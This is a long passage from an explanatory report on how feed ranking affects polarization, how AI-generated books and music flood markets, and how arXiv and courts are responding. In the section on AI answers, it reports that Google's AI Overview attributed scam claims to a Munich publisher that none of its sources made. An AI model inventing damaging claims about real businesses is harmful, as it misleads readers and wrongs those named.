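Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure of engagement. Their views on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president,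 Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Turning the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. The same index of political views moved by 0.02 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce, even though this group was three times as large. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

The ranked feed had a modestly larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%), and its share of liberal posts was also higher (33.0% against 32.0%). Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the software promoted whatever drew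 reactions, which in that place and year was conservative content, so it could push people leftwards elsewhere.

### Why the effect might not reverse

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people change whom they follow. Someone who turns on the ranked feed sees posts from activists she has never heard of, follows a few, and still sees their posts when she goes back to the chronological feed. If so, a person who has used the ranked feed for years would notice little political change after leaving it, and the same would be true of most Facebook users in 2020.

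The lists of accounts that some participants followed support this. People who turned ranking on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, and the increase in the political activists they followed was entirely among conservative ones. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

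This explanation also fits the studies in which people left a platform, because quitting removes followed accounts from view too. Quitting Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced a broad measure of political polarization, but about half of that reduction came from a question about whether people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Their feelings towards the parties didn't change significantly.

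The weak point is that only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. Given the margin of error, the shift in their views could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21, and the evidence on whom they followed comes from just 556 of them. Those who started on the chronological feed had also deliberately turned off X's default. They were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for serious news. The result held after the groups were weighted to match on such traits, but weighting couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control. People who dislike being steered might react to a ranked feed differently from people who never thought about it.

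The researchers also didn't turn ranking on and then off again for anyone, so they didn't observe whether people kept their new views without it. The most direct test would be to turn ranking on for similar volunteers, turn it off after seven weeks, and survey them some months later.

The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely affected, although the sample was too small to be sure. The result is from X in the summer of 2023. In August, Bonk (2026) reported newer research that points to a different problem on the same platform, in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

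### Moving the hostile posts

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed brought less abuse but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only how high certain hostile political posts appeared.

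The 1,256 participants used X on a computer during the 2024 presidential campaign while a browser extension reordered their "For You" feed as it loaded. According to an earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

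After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week pushing these posts far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
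| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Margin of error | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

A shift of two degrees is about as much as American attitudes changed in three years. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 20, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. When asked while scrolling, participants also reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on another 100-point scale, with the cleaner feed and about 5 points angrier with the more hostile one. These differences had faded by the survey after the experiment.

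Both margins of error extend nearly to zero, so the true effects on warmth could be tiny. Oddly, adding a quarter more hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. Perhaps a few such posts cause most of the harm, or perhaps the estimates are too imprecise to show the difference. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who already saw a fair amount of politics, and the researchers surveyed them only a day after the experiment ended.

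According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with the cleaner feed spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. The study's earlier draft reported the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues tested directly whether X's ranking makes people dislike their political opponents, and found no effect on affective polarization after seven weeks. The result above might suggest otherwise when combined with the audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranking selected more hostile political tweets. X's ranking may add too few hostile posts to produce a detectable effect, or the coldness toward opponents may wear off. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which changed feeds on three platforms for six months in 2024, reduced affective polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations.

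Ranked feeds are also unlikely to be the main source of American polarization, which had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with the same platforms don't show a consistent rise.

### What ranking teaches people to post

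All these experiments compare one reader with another, so they would miss any effect that reaches both. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), the communication researcher David Clementson argues that much of the harm may lie in such shared effects. Ranking rewards some messages over others, people who post learn which kinds spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everybody.

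Suppose the reporter can give her water story an angry headline or a calm one. In ranked feeds, the angry version reaches 3,000 people and the calm one 1,000. In chronological feeds, either would reach 2,000. Now suppose that researchers move 1% of her followers to a chronological feed:

| Followers on a chronological feed | Readers of the angry version | Readers of the calm version |
|---|---|---|
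| None | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 2,990 | 1,010 |
| All | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When only 1% of her followers are moved, she still has a strong incentive to write the angry headline, and the people in the experiment read it along with everyone else. Their opinions would match the control group's even if the headline had influenced both groups. Her incentive would disappear only if all or most of her followers moved.

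Clementson's article is a commentary and adds no data of its own, but the general point has wide support. Milli and colleagues say the Facebook experiment could not capture how ranking affects what people write. Guess and colleagues themselves suggested that ranking may still have influenced participants with chronological feeds through friends who had ranked feeds.

In the experiment that hid toxic posts, users' own posts also became less toxic, which is some evidence that people's posts respond to what they see. But that is imitation, and Clementson's argument depends on reward. A newspaper or politician chasing an audience might respond to rewards much more strongly than an ordinary user does. Or they might have settled on anger long before feeds existed, because angry headlines also sell papers.

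### Popularity that feeds itself

A feed can distort the picture even if nobody changes what they write. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform that ranks a fixed set of news items by popularity. An item's popularity is its number of clicks plus its number of likes and shares, multiplied by a weight that the platform chooses:

- Popularity = clicks + (weight × likes and shares)

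The model makes three assumptions about readers, each supported by earlier research. Readers prefer to click on items that seem to agree with them. They like or share an item only if it is close to what they already believe, and people with extreme beliefs do so more readily. They also click more on items near the top.

Suppose a moderate article about the water supply gets 70 clicks and 5 likes or shares, while an extreme one gets 30 clicks and 20 likes or shares:

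| Weight on likes and shares | Moderate article | Extreme article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 110 |

At a weight of 4, the extreme article ranks first although fewer than half as many people chose to read it. That position then brings it more readers. If 10 clicks move from the moderate article to the extreme one the next day, the scores become 80 and 120, and the gap doubles without any new likes or shares.

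Germano and colleagues show that giving likes and shares more weight in the ranking increases engagement, the platform's goal, but also makes what people read more polarized and, on average, further from the truth. Personalising the ranking polarizes readers further but has little effect on accuracy. They propose a tax on each like or share, which would make it less profitable for a platform to give them a high weight.

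The result depends heavily on the assumptions that people with extreme views like and share more and that extreme items are less accurate. The second assumption is built into the model, where news reports scatter around the truth, so those in the middle are closest to it. A lone reporter who says the water is unsafe while everyone else repeats the utility's denial would count as extreme in this model, and therefore less accurate.

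In early 2018, a Facebook update called "Meaningful Social Interactions" gave shares and reactions more weight, which allowed a partial test of the effects of engagement ranking. One study used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet, and especially Facebook, for political information with people who didn't. After the update, the first group became more likely to report extreme political positions, and its affective polarization rose relative to the second group's.

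Because the update reached all of Facebook's users, the comparison could include effects on what people posted. But people weren't randomly assigned to rely on Facebook. Both countries also held national elections that year, and a heated campaign may affect people who follow politics online more than people who don't. The study is a good reason to be cautious about the null results from 2020, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

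### How to find out

Testing how engagement ranking affects what people post requires changing the feeds of most of a poster's audience. A platform could choose, say, 200 towns at random and give nearly all residents of half of them a chronological feed for a year. Researchers could then compare what local newspapers, councillors and campaigners posted in the two sets of towns. The effect would be clearest in posts aimed at local readers, since 100 towns would be only a small part of a national politician's audience.

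Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that Australia's move to make chronological feeds the default may serve as a trial for other countries. Researchers could follow the same Australian accounts before and after the change and compare them with similar accounts in New Zealand. However, many users might switch back to a ranked feed, and Australians who post for a worldwide audience would still write for ranked feeds abroad. Researchers would need to start collecting posts well before the change, because they can't easily reconstruct later what a feed showed or which posts people deleted.

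X's published code allows an easier test. When X changes the weight on replies, for example, researchers can check whether posts that ask for replies become more or less common in the following weeks. X often changes several things at once, so a single change would prove little, but a pattern across many changes would be more convincing.

If headlines and political posts stayed the same after a large change in ranking, Clementson's argument would be much weaker. If they became calmer, the experiments on readers would have underestimated the effect of ranking. Researchers could then estimate the effect on readers by comparing public opinion in the two sets of towns.

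### A shared picture of events

People who regret the decline of editors often say that a newspaper or evening bulletin gave a whole city the same account of the day, so residents could argue about what to do rather than about what had happened. A personal feed gives each resident a different account. The German news experiment found that even one personalised slot narrowed what people read.

The clearest evidence that ranking displaces edited news comes from X. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. News outlets accounted for about 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, a fall of 58% in their main estimate. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, so the ranked feed showed more than twice as many posts from activists as from news outlets. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half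 of their share.

Many users had chosen to follow the outlets that the ranking demoted. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says more radical voices fill the space that traditional media leave.

A chronological feed isn't a neutral standard, though, because it favours accounts that post often. A news organisation may post dozens of times a day while a user's friends post once, so some of the drop in news may be a reasonable correction. Entertainment accounts gained even more than activists, rising from 42% to 52% of posts, so part of the space news lost went to jokes and sport. The figures cover only participants who installed the researchers' extension on a computer.

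It is less clear how much readers lost as a result. Guess and colleagues found no difference in political knowledge between the two kinds of feed on Facebook and Instagram. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not linked to a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett didn't isolate the effect of ranking, and his comparison would miss any harm that spread to people who don't use the platforms.

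Editors' shared account of the news has lost some of its audience but still reaches a large public. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of American adults said they regularly got news from television, compared with 50% from social media.

The shared account was also sometimes wrong. In May 2004 the New York Times's editors admitted in a published note that some of the paper's reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons, before and after the 2003 invasion, had not been rigorous enough. The reports had appeared on the front page of one of the country's most trusted newspapers, and other outlets had followed its lead. A feed that showed some readers sceptical specialists might have served them better.

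Editors also left people out. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed to explain the riots in American cities, criticised the press for reporting from a white point of view and employing very few Black journalists. Many Black residents therefore did not recognise their cities in the picture that newspapers presented as common to everybody. Social media has since let people publish accounts that editors would have ignored, and chronological feeds can carry those accounts as well as ranked feeds can.

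An editor's mistake does more damage than a single bad recommendation because it reaches every reader on the same day, but it is also easier to find and correct. Anyone could look up what the New York Times had printed, and critics could quote it to the editors, who eventually had to answer, though that took more than a year. If a ranked feed doesn't show half a city a warning about its water, no resident can see that this happened, and the platform doesn't have to publish a correction.

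## What changes when AI can both produce and explain content?

People made most of the posts, songs and articles in the studies so far. Generative AI, software that writes text or composes music on request, adds to the supply at almost no cost. Like editors, and unlike feeds, it can also summarise and explain existing work.

### Three times as many books

*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. More than half of the 2025 releases contained AI-written text, and the average new book had fewer readers.

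For the May 2026 version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel ran the 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through a commercial AI detector. It found almost no AI text in books released before 2023. If people had kept publishing at their 2022 pace, the growth in releases would imply nearly the same AI share as the detector found, which is a good reason to trust the detector.

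Books with AI text had 6 reader ratings on average, compared with 82 for other books. Much of that gap arises because new authors and those whose earlier books sold poorly adopted AI most. In comparisons between books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained.

Readers can be better off even when average quality falls. Suppose 100 guides to Portugal used to come out each year and 10 were worth reading. Now 300 come out and 16 are. The share of good guides has fallen from 10% to about 5%, but a reader who can find the good ones has more to choose from. A reader who picks at random is worse off, and has to open about 18 guides to reach a good one instead of about 9.

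Reimers and Waldfogel found something similar. The 200 most-used new books in each category and month were no better than before, but the books ranked below them were. Their estimate of what this is worth to readers, in consumer surplus, has changed a great deal between versions:

| Version | Estimated gain in consumer surplus from new books |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | A quarter to a half, in the long run |
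| NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary | About 5%, or 10% at the highest rate of releases |
| Revised paper, May 2026 | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025 |
| Newest abstract | "Only modestly", with no figure |

The method also changed. The summary describes comparing books from the old range of quality with books from the new one, while the May paper compares all of a year's releases with only those that contain no AI text. Even the 7.2% could range from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another, so "modestly" is the safest reading.

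The model also leaves out search time. An extra book in the model either helps a reader or makes no difference, so the model includes the benefit of six more good guides to Portugal but not the time spent on the nine more guides that someone without a filter has to open.

### Readers gain a little, writers earn less

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on other authors. They followed the daily sales of 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran an AI detector on the full text of each novel and classed it as substantially AI-written if the detector flagged more than 25% of it.

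These novels made up 20% of the sample and 12% of sales around their release. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026. By then they accounted for 31% of new entries to the top 25 in each genre, in rankings the researchers built from their sample. Eight such books under one author's name brought in $1.7 million. Shoppers couldn't easily avoid these novels, because Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but doesn't tell shoppers.

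Over the period, the number of sampled books selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold and quarterly revenue grew 9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because books sell less as they age and the sample began with only new ones. A fairer comparison counts each book's sales only up to 90 days after release. By that measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text.

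The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and revenue per AI-free book rose by 35%. This is consistent with AI books crowding out others, but readers' tastes may also have shifted towards fantasy for unrelated reasons, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations. A major publisher supplied the sales data, and the findings could help authors in copyright cases against AI companies, but the researchers chose the books without looking at their contents.

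Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found that the number and use of human-written books stayed stable. They measured ratings across all of Amazon's categories, while the study of novels measured money in a few crowded genres. Both results can be true if readers have slightly more to enjoy while each writer in those genres earns less.

### Half the new music, little of the listening

Deezer, a French music streaming service, reported in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads at the peak in June, but drew only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, such as when people use bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

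These figures don't show how much AI music people would choose to hear. Since 2025, Deezer has excluded every track it detects as fully AI-made from its algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists, and the company credits this for the low share. On Amazon, where AI novels compete in the same rankings as other novels, they reached a fifth of sales. Novels and songs differ in many ways, but Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks probably explains part of the gap.

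Listeners may also object to the idea of AI music more than to the sound. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one in a blind test, and 80% wanted labels. In November, Deezer (2026) reported that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Among 53,000 people who had joined from other services the month before, 57% already had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and one track in a library is not much. Still, some listeners had evidently saved music that they would say they didn't want.

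### Filtering by origin and by quota

Deezer's exclusion of AI music is automated moderation rather than curation. It resembles curation in that people at the company decided not to promote a whole class of music, but software applies the decision and nobody listens to the tracks. The detector classifies songs by origin, not quality, so an excellent AI song is excluded along with a bad one.

Deezer reports that its detector misses about 2 AI tracks in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. If people and machines each upload 90,000 tracks a day, the detector would miss about 180 AI tracks daily and wrongly flag up to nine human tracks, or up to about 3,300 human tracks a year. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

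Deezer's plan to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months is harder to defend. A track that Deezer never recommends will struggle to find listeners, so the company will be deleting music partly because its own filter made that music hard to find. In October, it also announced a setting that lets users hide AI music from their search results (Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026), which leaves that choice to the listener.

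On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where researchers post scientific papers before peer review, began limiting everyone to two new papers a month. It had received 40,363 papers that September, up from 20,569 in September 2024, and the 2026 papers produced almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice looks like.

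Preprint submissions kept rising despite a cap on papers per author. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported about 42,000 papers in October. A per-person cap limits the most prolific authors, but the total can still rise if more people submit one or two papers each.

A quota makes authors choose among their own papers without anyone else having to assess them. A researcher with five finished papers has to pick two for the month. This works much like publishers' financial risk, the old filter Clay Shirky described. Here the author risks part of her monthly allowance, and because rejected papers count towards the limit, she has a reason to check her work first. Amazon limits authors too, but its cap of three new books a day, introduced in 2023, would still allow more than 1,000 a year.

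Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let its volunteers' available time set the pace of published science. In her view, a scientist who uses AI to get from question to result in days is still doing human science, because she chooses the questions and judges the results. The objection is strongest for careful researchers who work fast, since arXiv's quota treats them the same as people who post AI output they haven't read.

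Other arXiv rules aim more directly at quality. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. Since late 2025, computer scientists have also had to get review articles and position papers through peer review elsewhere before posting them, according to The Decoder. This brings back curation, because human reviewers decide whether a paper is worth reading. But arXiv relies on journals and conferences for that judgement, and their reviewers face the same surge of papers.

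### An answer instead of a list

Search engines used to return a list of links and leave the reader to interpret them. Google now often puts an AI Overview, a short text its software writes from several web pages, above the links. The software finds sources, selects from them, orders the points and explains them, so it does all four jobs of a newspaper's front page.

An AI summary can pass Herbert Simon's test by replacing several pages of reading with a paragraph. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that showed one. Summaries tend to appear for questions that a short answer can settle, so they probably caused only part of the difference.

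The time saved is worth less if the answer is wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Poor sourcing was the most common problem. The study covered chatbots but not Google's overviews, and its raters work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. Developers have also replaced the models it tested, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of error to expect than about today's error rate.

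### Whose words?

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publishing house. The AI overview for that search began by saying the suspicion was justified. It said the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name, and it advised readers on what to do. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. The software had apparently confused the publisher with other companies.

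On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making the claims and treated the overview as Google's own statement. The judges noted that the overview organised the material in new wording and included claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the software and controlled how it worked.

German law normally doesn't require search engines to check the pages they link to, because without search engines nobody could use the internet's "flood of data". The judges held that this protection doesn't extend to AI overviews, since the links already make the flood manageable. They also rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI answers against the sources. A newspaper remains responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and an overview that users had to check every time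 would lose most of its usefulness.

The judges also pointed out that if Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have no remedy, because it couldn't sue the websites for a claim they had never made. When a feed promotes a false post, there is at least an author who can be asked to correct it.

The ruling is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google said it would appeal, according to Deutsche Welle's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Google maintains that overviews are meant to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Because the publisher had complained twice, the judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg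 and Hamm that reach similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question.

### What stays scarce

AI has made it much easier to find out what something means. A resident can paste the water utility's test results into a chatbot and learn within seconds how the lead level compares with the legal limit, then ask what that level means for a baby. The retired chemist spent five hours explaining the same results. People value help like this. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports that American users surveyed in March 2026 would want $124.50 a month on average to give up generative AI, up from $98 the previous July. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the value. These figures cover every use of generative AI, not just explanation, and they don't subtract losses to the people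 whose work it draws on.

Deciding whether to trust something is harder to automate, though software can do part of it. The Munich judges thought Google could have compared the overview with its sources, which would have caught the false claims. But if the utility's own statement is false, an overview that matches its sources will repeat the falsehood. Somebody still has to obtain the test results that the utility is hiding, whether or not AI helps to analyse them. Catalini, Hui and Wu's argument about scarce checking applies best to this part of interpretation.

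Someone must also be accountable for false answers. A company can be liable for its software, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes, so this need for accountability does not guarantee work for human interpreters. Liability may lead the company to spend more on checking, or to say less. Suppose an overview earns 1p each time someone reads it, and a claim about a particular business carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dispute that costs £20,000. The expected cost is £20, so the overview needs at least 2,000 reads to cover it. The company would explain famous businesses and stay silent about small ones, including those that cheat their customers. Newspapers face a similar risk from libel suits, but they have more reason to take it when readers pay them to expose fraud.

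The strongest reason to expect interpretation to stay scarce is that AI answers can reduce the income that funds it. The reporter's check of the utility's figures costs £400. If her newspaper earns 5p from each of 10,000 residents who visit the story, it takes in £500 and covers that cost. If AI answers halve the visits, it takes in £250 and loses money. The residents who read the overview this time are no worse off, and may have saved a few minutes. But the newspaper may not pay for the next check, leaving the overview with only the utility's press release to summarise.

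A newspaper could avoid this by selling more subscriptions or charging AI companies for its work, and some reporting survives on donations or public money. Explainers who add no new facts are in a weaker position, because software can now do much of their work. How much checking disappears depends on how many investigations barely covered their costs.

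## Can a feed be ranked for something better than engagement?

People chose the weights in X's ranking code and could choose different ones. Software that predicts whether a user will reply to a post can also predict whether she would call it worth her time, or whether people on both sides of an argument would approve of it. Several research teams have tried such rankings. The effects have mostly been small, and some have been for the worse.

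### Four other goals

A platform can rank posts by what users say they value. Users won't rate every post, but the platform can survey some of them about some posts and train a model to predict the other answers. In the earlier example, with replies weighted 10, the furious thread about the utility's chief executive scored 0.54 and the notice about boiling water scored 0.20. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the notice worth her time, and a 20% chance for the thread. If that prediction gets a weight of 1, the notice rises to 0.80 and the thread to 0.74. Any weight above 0.85 puts the notice first. Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' own ratings, which made feeds less angry but showed people more posts from their own side.

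A feed can also aim for quality, for example by favouring news outlets that experts rate as reliable. Because the rating applies to the whole outlet, a careless article in a highly rated newspaper gets the same boost as a careful one. To reduce toxicity, software estimates how likely readers are to find a post insulting or hateful and subtracts that estimate from the post's score.

Bridging means favouring posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. The technology researcher Aviv Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, proposed it as a way for platforms to reduce division. One simple method multiplies the two sides' approval rates:

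| Post | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 0.045 |
| Shared | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The two posts have nearly the same average rate, and if side A had twice as many users as side B, the one-sided post would get more likes, 62% to 50%. The product of the two sides' rates is more than five times as high for the shared post, however many users each side has. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the lower of the two rates instead, which gives the one-sided post 0.05 and the shared post 0.50.

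X's Community Notes, which uses bridging to choose explanatory notes for posts, infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, using a version of matrix factorisation, instead of starting with two known sides. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), an analysis of about a million raters, notes about scams win agreement easily, while notes about elections and Gaza seldom do. Bridging is therefore least useful on the most divisive subjects.

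*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes two other ways to estimate whether a post bridges. A platform can survey users about how warmly they feel towards each party and check which posts they had just seen, or use software to look for signs such as contempt in the text. These methods can give different results. For example, both sides might approve of a contemptuous post about a swindler.

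### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen items of each feed to the team's server, which changed them and sent them back. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

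| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as a liberal sceptical about immigration | Not significant |
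| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 news outlets rated as reliable, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States, which makes the reduction equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of that rise, or only about one year when measured in standard deviations. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not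 everybody would call progress.

An effect this small could also be due to chance. With ten main outcomes, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test even if none had really changed. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared a control group, so an oddity in that group would have affected every comparison. Piccardi and colleagues had also found a small fall in polarization after moving hostile posts down on X.

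The trial gives little support to bridging by approval. Only one ranker, Diverse Approval, resembled the worked example, and its effect on polarization was not significant. Even that ranker used a language model to predict what each party would like, and nobody systematically checked the predictions against real Democrats and Republicans. The two rankers that did best moved hostile posts down or added news, although the study was too small to show that they were better than the other three.

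Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, changes of 12 to 22 seconds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it can't explain the pattern.

Participants also reported slightly more bad experiences, with an index of these reports worsening by 0.04 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this. The team suggests that more news about the other party may simply be unpleasant, or that the rankers needed more testing with users. Add News was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but had no significant effect on it. The rankers also did not affect well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence, though trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

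The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that adopted a ranker everywhere might see larger effects. Stray and colleagues also expect politicians and journalists to write differently once different posts succeed, which is David Clementson's argument about rewards in reverse. Both expectations are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the final survey, though dropout rates were similar across rankings.

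### Turning down the loudest accounts

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues built three feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of politically extreme users and people who post very often.

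According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-ranked feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People who saw the engagement-ranked feed also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. The third, diversified feed showed less toxic content than the engagement-ranked one, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. None of the feeds significantly changed what people posted, liked or shared.

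Accounts of the third feed differ on whether its ranking judged what posts said. Northwestern University says it moved very frequent posters down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the team made no top-down decision about content and only evened out whose voices people heard. If the ranker did score toxicity, some of the fall in toxic posts is unsurprising, because it was designed to produce one. If it didn't, the result is more interesting, because showing less of a few accounts would have made the feed less toxic without anyone judging what they wrote.

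Bluesky's users lean left, and many presumably chose it over X, so a gentler feed may suit them better than it would suit Facebook's users.

### Agreement or accuracy?

Bridging rewards agreement, but people can agree on something false. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, therefore tested a second goal, called intelligence-based ranking. It shows liberals the posts that conservatives voted for and liberals passed over, and does the reverse for conservatives. The idea is that each side has arguments the other neglects.

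About 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 Americans then gave their opinion on each topic, saw three posts about it chosen by one of five methods, and gave their opinion again.

An earlier version, by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), gives the detailed results. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and counted how often one condition's group did better, so 50% is a tie:

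| Compared with | Bridging brought opinions closer together | Intelligence-based ranking made the group's forecast more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the user's own side liked | 65% | 60% |
| Posts with the most votes, up or down | 38% | 17% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% |

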